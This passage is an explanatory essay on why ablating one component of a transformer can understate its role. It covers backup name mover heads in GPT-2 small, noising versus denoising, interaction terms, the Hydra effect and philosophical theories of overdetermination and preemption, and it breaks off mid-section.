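# Redundancy across layers in language models, and why removing one part at a time understates what it does

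## How researchers remove parts of a transformer to learn what they do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. One of its standard experiments is ablation, in which a researcher switches off one part of the network, runs it again, and measures the part's contribution by how much worse the network performs. This can understate a part's contribution in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and a later layer can make up for the loss of an earlier one or already carry the same information. Performance then drops only slightly even though the part matters. Such overlap between layers is called redundancy across layers.

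The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. They found three small parts of the model, called name mover heads, that pick out the remaining name and copy it to the output. Removing all three at once shrank the model's lead for "Mary" over "John" by only 5%. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the lead fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. The drops were small because other heads, which normally contribute little to the answer, took over the copying.

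### The running sum and the score

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads it and adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end of GPT-2 small it amounts to

r = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

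where e is the initial encoding, a₁ is what the attention part of the first layer added, m₁ is what its MLP added, and so on. No layer can delete an earlier contribution. It can only add a vector that cancels it.

The attention part of each layer consists of several attention heads (12 in GPT-2 small). A head gives a weight to each position up to the current one, gathers information from the positions with large weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only heads move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It maps the vector to a longer list of numbers (the neurons), applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back into the stream. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its output to the stream, from a whole layer down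 to a single neuron.

After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the stream vector by a number σ proportional to the vector's size. A final matrix then turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. On the IOI task, researchers usually track the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 across 100,000 example sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". If the difference fell by 5%, "Mary" would still be about 29 times as probable.

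Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference between the correct and wrong names more than other scores. Components that favour all names equally don't affect it, because they raise both logits by the same amount. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to the difference does so whatever the other components have done. Probability is not linear in this way, and the same 2-logit increase can raise it by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, when the model favours the wrong name, indiscriminate damage lowers that name's logit, which the logit difference registers as an improvement.

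### What to put in the gap

A researcher who ablates a component must choose a replacement for its output, because the later layers still require a vector as input. The choice of replacement affects the result.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the simplest method, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the missing component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. This average keeps only the information that the prompts share. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary indirect object identification (IOI) sentences would still have included the information that one name occurs twice, which is half of what the model needs to solve the task.

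Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on some other input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the usual argument for it, which is that zeros and averages both push the model away from any state it could reach. Individual replacements can give very different results, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each measurement.

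Zero, mean and resample ablation can all overstate a component's importance. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the harm from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which may carry false information or conflict with what other components supply. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage, measured as the departure from the intact model's predictions. On IOI, for the median component, that damage was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. The best constant also carries no information about the input, so the excess damage from the other methods must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation reduces this overstatement, but it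 can still understate a component's importance because later layers run freely after the replacement and any loss they make up for stays hidden.

The three methods also remove different amounts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used pairs of statements, one true and one false, to place every replacement value on a single scale. The component's normal value is +1, its value on the partner statement is −1, and the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, is 0. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation may remove most of one component's signal but little of another's.

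An easy coding mistake can keep an experiment from isolating the attention head it is meant to remove. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that zeroing a slice of the attention layer's output removes a bit of every head, because a matrix has already mixed the heads together by that stage.

### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching is similar to ablation but more controlled. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, saves the internal values from one run, and inserts some of them into the other. For example, both prompts might mention John and Mary, but the clean one ends with "John gave a drink to" and the corrupted one with "Mary gave a drink to". This changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John" and keeps nearly everything else the same. Patching then finds the components that handle this difference, but misses those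 that both prompts need equally, such as whatever establishes that a name should come next.

Researchers can patch in either direction. In noising, they put a corrupted value into the clean run and see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests often give different results.

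Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the encodings of both words, because corrupting any one of them breaks the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't recover the answer while "Peace" is still corrupted.

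Noising and denoising also give different results in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured one of the IOI name movers, head 9 in layer 9, both ways. Noising gave it the lower score. Other heads can compensate for it in the clean run, while in the corrupted run it may be the only one supplying the right name. The size of the difference between the two methods depends on the corrupted prompt. When the researchers only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.919). When they put in three random names, the correlation dropped to 0.509, so a ranking of heads by importance depends partly on the prompts.

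### Direct and total effect

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can also measure a component without removing it. Hold σ at its value from the normal run, and the logit difference splits exactly into one share per component:

share of component i = (u_Mary − u_John) · cᵢ / σ

Here cᵢ is the vector that the component added, and u_Mary and u_John are the directions in the stream that the final matrix maps to "Mary" and "John". This share is the component's direct effect, the change in score that would follow if its output became zero while every other component kept its normal output. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in score when later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream.

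Rushing and Nanda give a small example. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Remove it with everything else frozen and the logit falls by 0.5. Remove it and let the later layers recompute, and the logit falls by only 0.2. Later changes in the network have made up the other 0.3, and that 0.3 is the self-repair:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

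If the logit had instead fallen by 0.9, the formula would give −0.4, meaning that later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

Before these measurements, it was natural to expect a component's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing it takes away its own contribution and should also disrupt whatever reads from it. Some components do have a total effect but no direct effect. In the IOI sentence, certain heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. They write at that position, but the model produces the answer at the last one, so their information can reach the output only through other heads. These heads would look useless if we measured only direct effects. Total effect, however, misses a head that writes the answer itself but has a substitute later in the model.

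### Circuits and features

Researchers usually go beyond single components and look for a circuit, the set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. The IOI circuit found by Wang and colleagues contains 26 heads. To test it, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

A circuit can pass that kind of test, for faithfulness, while missing whole branches. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the substitute heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's score was 0.46 away. The simple circuit and the full model diverged only when the researchers removed further heads from both, because the full model had substitute heads that could take over. In their survey of the field, *Understanding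 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name redundant pathways among the reasons researchers rarely find a circuit that is strictly both necessary and sufficient.

Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, directions in the space of a model's internal vectors that are active on one recognisable kind of input. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the vectors found at one place in the model. Given a vector h, its encoder produces a much longer list of numbers z, and its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

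‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each input therefore activates only a few directions, and a researcher can try to name each direction from the texts that activate it.

A sparse autoencoder of this kind reads activations from only one site. If it finds a direction for refusing requests, adding or removing that direction may well change whether the model refuses. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may still have other representations of refusal in other layers. As with a head, a researcher who deletes a feature and sees little change may have deleted only one of several copies.

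### What a small effect can mean

When removing one part barely changes the output, the part may have had no role on those inputs, or its work may be spread across layers, with later ones compensating, holding copies or sharing the job. A single ablation score can't distinguish these cases. The score may also be small because it could barely change, as when the model was already failing the task. A large effect can mislead too, because the ablation may have given later layers false information (spoofing) or disrupted their computation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* therefore calls for comparing the ablated head with random heads and with heads from the same layer, whether the effect is small or large, on data that wasn't used to choose the head.

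Wang and colleagues could remove any one MLP after the first layer of GPT-2 small, and the model still performed the indirect object identification (IOI) task well. When they removed all eleven, it could not perform the task at all. The later MLPs therefore look dispensable only when tested one at a time. However, removing all eleven also gives the remaining attention heads inputs unlike any they received in training, so the collapse does not show how many of the eleven the task needs.

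## Why a part that matters can have no effect when removed alone

GPT-2 small still works after losing any one of its eleven later MLPs, but fails after losing all eleven. Several arrangements of parts could produce a result like this, and four small invented models show how they differ. In each model, every component is on (1) in the normal run, and removing it switches it off (0). The effect of a removal is the drop in the output.

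### Four small models

In the either-or model, the output is 1 if component a or component b is on. If both are on, removing either one alone has an effect of 0, because the other keeps the output at 1. Removing both drops the output to 0, an effect of 1.

The split model has ten layers that each add 0.1 to the output. Removing one layer lowers the output by 0.1, and removing all ten lowers it by 1, which is the sum of the single effects, so no layer compensates for the loss of another. But each effect is small, and a researcher who ignores effects below 0.2 will discard all ten layers.

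In the serial model, the output is a times b, so removing a, b, or both lowers it by 1. Here, single removals overstate the combined effect of the two parts, because their separate effects add up to 2 instead of 1.

The three-way either-or model outputs 1 if any of a, b and c is on. When all three are on, removing any one or two of them leaves the output at 1. The output falls only when all three are removed, so a researcher who tests every component and every pair will conclude that none of them matters. Testing larger sets quickly takes more compute, because the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

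Only the two either-or models are redundant in the strict sense that one part can do the job without the other. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal test, which measures how much adding a component to each possible set of other components improves the model's predictions. The component's unique part is the smallest of these gains. Its redundant part is its gain when added alone minus the smallest gain, and its synergistic part is the largest gain minus its gain when added alone. With prediction error defined as 1 minus the output, component a in the either-or model has a gain of 1 alone and 0 when b is present, so it is wholly redundant. The three-way version gives the same result. A layer of the split model has a gain of 0.1 in every setting, so its contribution is wholly unique. In the serial model, a has a gain of 0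 alone and 1 when b is present, so its contribution is wholly synergistic.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat every circuit as a combination of OR, AND and ADDER gates, their names for the either-or, serial and split arrangements. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task needed.

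A real component whose response levels off comes close to a switch that either of two inputs can turn on. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that feed a third, where either one alone pushes the third nearly to its ceiling. Suppose the third neuron's output is the logistic function of −3 + 6a + 6b. It is 0.9999 with both neurons on, 0.953 with one and 0.047 with neither. Removing one neuron lowers the output by less than 0.05, and removing both lowers it by 0.95. The two neurons can detect different things. In Mueller's example, one detects geography terms and the other political terms, and both feed a neuron that predicts country names. They look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts could reveal the difference.

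### Interaction terms

Write E(A) for the effect of removing the set of components A. The interaction of a and b is what their joint removal costs beyond the two separate removals:

I(a, b) = E(a, b) − E(a) − E(b)

This comes to 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the either-or model and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the serial model. For any two layers of the split model, it is 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. A positive value means the two can stand in for each other, while a negative value means removing one already destroys some of what the other would have contributed.

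For larger sets, the Möbius formula isolates what is new at each size:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) · E(A), summed over all subsets A of T

Here |T| is the number of components in T. For three components the formula gives

I(a, b, c) = E(a, b, c) − E(a, b) − E(a, c) − E(b, c) + E(a) + E(b) + E(c)

The effect of removing any set of components equals the sum of I(T) over all its non-empty subsets T, where the term for a single component is the effect of removing it alone. In the three-way either-or model, all the single and pair terms are 0 and the triple term is 1.

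For groups of three or more components, the sign of a term no longer identifies redundancy. In a three-way serial model, a × b × c, removing one, two or all three components has an effect of 1. Each pair term is therefore −1, and the triple term is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1, the same as in the three-way either-or model. The joint effect minus the three single effects distinguishes the two models, since it is 1 for the either-or model and −2 for the serial one.

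Scores that report one number per pair can also mislead when three inputs act together. Aghilar and colleagues use the example of a model that outputs whether an odd number of its three inputs are on, so only all three together determine the answer. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, which misses the interaction. Others are plus or minus a quarter, which falsely suggests a two-way interaction.

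Gong and colleagues prove an identity that makes the higher terms easier to reach. Let S be the primary set, the components that a researcher already knows to carry a behaviour, and let u be some other component. Then

effect of removing u once S is gone = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over all subsets R of S

The empty subset contributes u's ordinary effect. Every other term in the sum is an interaction between u and one or more parts in S, so the increase in u's effect after S is removed gives the total of those interactions without measuring each one separately. Their search procedure, conditional co-ablation, relies on this. The total depends on which parts are in S. In the three-way either-or model, removing only a first leaves c's effect at 0, but removing both a and b first raises it to 1. Positive and negative interactions can also cancel in the total.

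### A dormant backup can look like an irrelevant part

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of the intact model, taken one component at a time, can fail to reveal a backup at all. Their example has a primary set, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone. Both b and n have an activation of 1, and the model's logits are

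z = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

where w is some change in the logits, such as one that favours "Mary". The component n doesn't appear in the formula.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 regardless of b, so removing b changes nothing, and neither does removing n. The derivative of the logits with respect to b is (1 − q) · w, which is 0, and the derivative with respect to n is also 0. Because b and n have the same activation, derivative and single-ablation effect, any score computed from these three quantities is the same for both. This includes single ablation itself and the standard methods that estimate its effect from gradients. Removing the primary set changes q to 0, so the bracket equals b and b supplies all of w. Removing b as well then removes that contribution, while removing n still has no effect.

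The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that trained models resemble it. It also requires the backup to be perfectly dormant, since a backup that contributes a little in the intact model has an effect that could be detected. The proof covers only the measurements listed, which do not include denoising. Putting the clean value of b into a run where both b and the primary set are off would restore w and so distinguish b from n.

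The bracket can be rewritten as q + b − qb, which stays the same if q and b trade places. Removing the primary set alone therefore has no effect either, because b replaces it completely. The proof takes the primary set as given, but a researcher who relied on removal would not have found it. In real models, removal can still give a search its starting point because backups are usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a backup that replaces about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing the original component still shows about 30% of its effect.

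### What noising and denoising measure

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the exact difference between a component's noising score and its denoising score. The output depends on the component's value and on everything that reaches later layers without passing through it, which they call the bypass. Either can be in its clean state (1) or its corrupted state (0). Write Y(bypass, component) for the output. There are four possible runs:

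- Y(1, 1) is the clean run.
- Y(1, 0) is the clean run with the component noised.
- Y(0, 1) is the corrupted run with the component denoised.
- Y(0, 0) is the corrupted run.

The two patching scores are then

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves a remainder, INT:

INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus INT. Denoising keeps the bypass corrupted throughout, so any change in the output must come through the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. ("Indirect" is a term from causal mediation analysis that means "by way of the component", not the opposite of the direct effect on the logits.) INT is the extra effect the component has when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and noising always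 includes it.

The arithmetic holds in the small models if the corrupted prompt switches every component off. In the either-or model, where b is the bypass around a, Y(0, 0) is 0 and the other three outputs are 1. Noising a has an effect of 0, denoising it has an effect of 1, and INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In the serial model, only Y(1, 1) is 1, so noising a has an effect of 1, denoising it has an effect of 0, and INT is +1.

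| Model | Noising one component | Denoising one component | INT | Removing all components | Joint effect minus single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| Split, ten layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Serial | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Three-way either-or | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

In the three-way model, removing one or two components cannot reveal the redundancy, but a single denoising run does, because the corrupted prompt has already switched off the two components that are not being restored. If the prompt left one of those two on, the run would not reveal the redundancy either.

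Chen and colleagues use the same contrast to sort the connections in a circuit. Noising recovers whole AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers whole OR and ADDER gates. A connection that only noising finds therefore belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. If the two searches aren't equally strict, some ADDER connections are misclassified.

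Most circuit searches use noising alone. Those that estimate effects from gradients miss both branches of an OR gate. Those that remove connections one after another, without restoring them, find one branch, because the second branch starts to matter once the first is gone. The resulting circuit can pass a faithfulness test without the other branch, and the order of the search can affect which branch is missing.

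#### Two opposite signs for redundancy

INT is negative for redundancy, while the joint interaction of the previous pages is positive. Both describe the same thing from opposite ends. Treat the bypass as if it were a second component and remove it together with the first. The joint interaction is

[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)] − [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] − [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] = −INT

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both conventions. They write INT for one component and its bypass, and xINT for the interaction among several patched components. xINT is the Möbius term defined above.

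The mirror image is exact only between a component and the rest of the model, and it can fail between two chosen components. Suppose a passes a signal to b, b passes it to the output, and there is no other route. Removing a, b or both lowers the output by 1, so their joint interaction is −1, as in the serial model. But denoising a also restores the output, because b recomputes its value from the clean signal. Noising and denoising give the same effect for each component, and INT is 0 for both.

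#### Why there is always a way around

Each component of a transformer can only add to the residual stream, so the later layers also receive information that bypasses it. For an attention head, this bypass consists of what was already in the stream and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. For an MLP, it is the stream that the MLP read from. A change to the prompt usually alters both the component's output and the bypass, and the later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the two.

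How large INT can be depends on how far each of them moves and on how sharply the later computation bends. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, let δ_B be the same difference for the bypass, and let Ψ be the function that turns the stream at that point into the final score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ · H̄ · δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

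H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The maximum is the strongest curvature anywhere in that parallelogram. Noising and denoising both measure how Ψ changes when the stream moves by δ_M, but from starting points that lie δ_B apart. Their results can differ only if the slope of Ψ changes between those points, and second derivatives measure that change.

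If the component and the bypass push in the same direction, INT is negative when the response curve levels off and positive when it accelerates. For the logistic neuron above, INT is 0.9999 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.047, or about −0.86.

INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if their effects on the score add within the parallelogram, as they do wherever Ψ is linear. This is why the choice of corrupted prompt matters so much. When two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On the IOI task with three random names, where the two rankings already disagreed in GPT-2 small, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. With those names, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small scores 2.575 under denoising and 0.294 under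 noising, which matches the pattern of the either-or model.

Noising and denoising can agree even when components are redundant, though. If the clean and corrupted runs both lie where the response has levelled off, both methods will measure an effect near zero and miss the component.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long argued over cases like the either-or model. What lawyers call the but-for test counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller points out that researchers who ablate or patch a component are applying this test to a neural network, and that their methods share its weaknesses.

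In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, this is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, it is preemption. The but-for test fails in both cases because the bottle would still break if only one of them threw.

Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, because the main head's activity cancels the backup's influence. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their contributions usually add up, as in the split model, and each remains measurable. Mueller also expects preemption to be easier to investigate. A researcher can find the main component by ablation, then keep it ablated and see which other components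 begin to matter. This works only if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup, ablating the main component leaves the output unchanged.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repairs the test by letting it hold other facts fixed. A set of events X is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

- X and the outcome both happened.
- There is some set of other variables such that, if they keep their actual values while X changes, the outcome no longer happens.
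- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the preemption case, Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. There is no fact we could similarly hold fixed that would make the outcome depend on Billy's throw.

Researchers do much the same when they measure a head's direct effect. They freeze the other components, which keeps any backup from responding. But freezing doesn't help with simultaneous overdetermination. In the either-or model, if b is held at its actual value of 1, the output stays at 1 even when a is removed.

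Halpern's definition of a cause distinguishes cases where an outcome needs two events from cases where either event is enough. For example, lightning might strike a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needs both, each is a cause. If either is enough, the cause is the two together, and each is only part of it. Halpern's two earlier versions of the definition called each event a cause in both cases.

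Whether a part counts as a cause also depends on how finely we describe the outcome. Halpern shows that if the model of the fire includes how it started or how intense it was, the lightning and the match each become a cause. Similarly, two heads may both raise the logit of "Mary" when either would be enough to make it the top answer. Removing one of them then changes the logit but not the answer.

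Conversely, if we describe the split model's output more coarsely, recording only whether it is at least 0.5, removing any single layer makes no difference, because the output stays at or above 0.5 even with any five of the ten layers removed. This is relevant to an objection Mueller considers, that these puzzles concern yes-or-no causes while neural networks are continuous. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some cut-off, which turns graded effects back into yes-or-no ones.

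Freezing can also mislead. Andreas and Guenther (2022) object that the strategy counterfactual theories use for overdetermination and preemption gives the wrong result for switches. In a case Halpern discusses, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station, so the train arrives either way. If we hold fixed that the train did not use the left-hand track and then undo the switch, the train has no route to the station, so the engineer's action counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern responds by giving less weight to abnormal situations, such as a train not taking the track it was switched onto. A partly frozen transformer can also be in a state that no prompt would produce. A large effect in such a run may mean only that the component determined which of two equally good routes was used.

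#### No effect and no backup

Removing a component can also have no effect on the output when there is no redundancy. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it. If survival is an output of 1, removing the boulder lowers the output by 0, removing the ducking lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 0. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, which has the opposite sign from redundancy.

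Circuit searches that keep only components with an effect on the final output will miss parts like the boulder. Mueller studied a feature that helps a small language model, Pythia-70M, continue numbered lists. An earlier search based on the model's output had found this feature but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, the search found detectors for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

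### What "true importance" could mean for a backed-up part

Suppose part b can completely replace part a. If importance means the difference that a makes, then a has no importance, and the ablation score is correct. This is the right answer for someone who wants to shrink the model by deleting only a.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer for someone who wants to know how the model produced its output. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, distinguishes dependence, which the but-for test captures, from production, in which one event helps to bring another about. Suzy's throw produced the broken glass even though the glass would have broken without it. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, similarly argues that philosophers have conflated two concepts of causation, and cites the puzzle of overdetermination as evidence. On this view, a name mover that writes "Mary"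 to the output is important however many backups it has. Hall admits that production is harder to define than dependence. In a transformer, the direct effect is a reasonable measure of production for heads that write the answer themselves, but not for heads that act through other heads.

Another possibility is to assign importance to sets, as Halpern's definition does when it makes the pair the cause and each member part of that cause. Other definitions treat each member as a cause by itself. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one family of these, in which a cause is a necessary element of some set that is sufficient for the outcome. In the either-or model, a and b are each sufficient alone, so each is a cause.

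Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each part a share instead. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this part. Its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

and parts that are not causes get 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the either-or model each component gets 1/2, in the three-way version 1/3, and in the serial model 1.

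Degrees of responsibility differ between overdetermination and preemption. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives Suzy and Billy 1/2 each when their rocks hit at the same time. When Suzy's rock arrives first, Chockler and Halpern give her 1/2 and Billy 0. A backup that never acted therefore gets no responsibility for the output, even though the model would depend on it if the main part failed.

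The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, also divides the credit. It averages the effect of removing a component over every possible order of removing all the components. It gives each component 1/2 in both the either-or model and the serial model, so it can't distinguish a part with a perfect substitute from an indispensable one.

Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is one causal relation for such definitions to capture. In his view, philosophers should describe the many ways events can depend on one another instead of looking for the single correct one. That seems the most useful view for neural networks as well, since the competing definitions differ only in which removal results count as "importance", not in what those results are. An engineer who deletes one head needs to know the effect of removing it alone, while a researcher who claims to have removed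 a behaviour from a model needs to know the effect of removing every part that could carry it.

Mueller warns that when researchers search over single components, the ones they miss may not be random. If models store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, single removals will overlook the same kinds every time. This bias matters to researchers who might otherwise accept a few misses because there are so many combinations to search.

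## What happens when one head or one layer is removed

Wang and colleagues came across backup heads while checking whether their account of the indirect object identification (IOI) task was complete. They had found the name movers with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced value can reach the output only along chosen routes. For each head in GPT-2 small, they swapped in its output from a sentence with three random names, kept the other heads frozen, and measured how far the logit difference fell. It fell most for heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, counting from zero. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

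Most kinds of head in the circuit come in several copies, so the researchers removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. This reduced the logit difference by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still removed and found that other heads had large direct effects on the answer. They excluded heads that already had another role in the circuit, picked the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, and named them backup name movers. They call this choice arbitrary, so another cut-off might give more or fewer than eight backups in GPT-2 small.

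Only four of the eight spare name movers behaved much like name movers before the removal. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one attended to the second "John". A researcher searching the intact model might therefore have recognised only half of the spares.

Besides the backups, two heads that normally lower the score of the right name also changed. Both lowered it less, and one even began to raise it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to those two heads.

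A model never loses parts in normal use, so it is unclear why it would have substitutes for them. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout. This training method sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, so the model learns not to depend on any one of them. They also thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, though parts may look redundant on a single narrow task.

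### The Hydra effect

In July 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation in a much larger model trained without dropout. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The model, from the Chinchilla family, had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which it should complete with "baseball".

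Researchers used resample ablation to remove one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt. They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, minus the average logit across the vocabulary.

The experiment compares two sets of direct effects. The first comes from the intact run, where the researchers calculated how much each layer's own output added to the tracked logit. They then ablated layer k and calculated the same quantity for every layer again. Layers before k cannot change, and the direct effect of layer k itself falls to about zero, so every other change is a response by something later in the network. The sum of these changes is the compensatory effect. For an ablated attention layer, it is

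CE = Σ [DE′(a_l) − DE(a_l)] for l from k + 1 to 32, plus Σ [DE′(m_l) − DE(m_l)] for l from k to 32

Here a_l and m_l are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in layer l, DE is a direct effect in the intact run, and DE′ is the same effect after the ablation. The MLP sum starts at k because the MLP in layer k comes after the attention part.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention layer adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball". When we remove it, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and a later MLP's rises from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6, and the later layers make up for 70% of the removed contribution.

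In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. The contribution of attention layer 20 grew substantially, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLPs, which had been lowering the logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

Across all prompts, a layer's direct effect was a poor guide to its total effect except in the late layers. For most prompts and layers the direct effect was the larger of the two. The pattern depended on depth:

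- Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they influence the answer through later layers.
- In the middle layers, the compensatory effect closely followed the direct effect of the ablated layer.
- The last layers had mainly direct effects, since few layers remained to respond.

To measure how closely compensation followed the loss, the researchers fitted a straight line for each layer, with one point per prompt. The fit was tightest at layer 23, where the size of the loss explained 92% of the variance in the size of the response. The share of the lost logit that was restored is a separate quantity, given by the slope of the line. It was about 70% in the middle layers and below 100% at every layer past the thirteenth. Ablation scores for these layers therefore still contained some signal, but much less than the layers' direct effects would suggest.

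### Repair and erasure

McGrath and colleagues distinguish two ways a later layer can hide the effect of a removal. Let x be what a layer contributes, normally u, and let f be the response of a later layer, so that the output is x + f.

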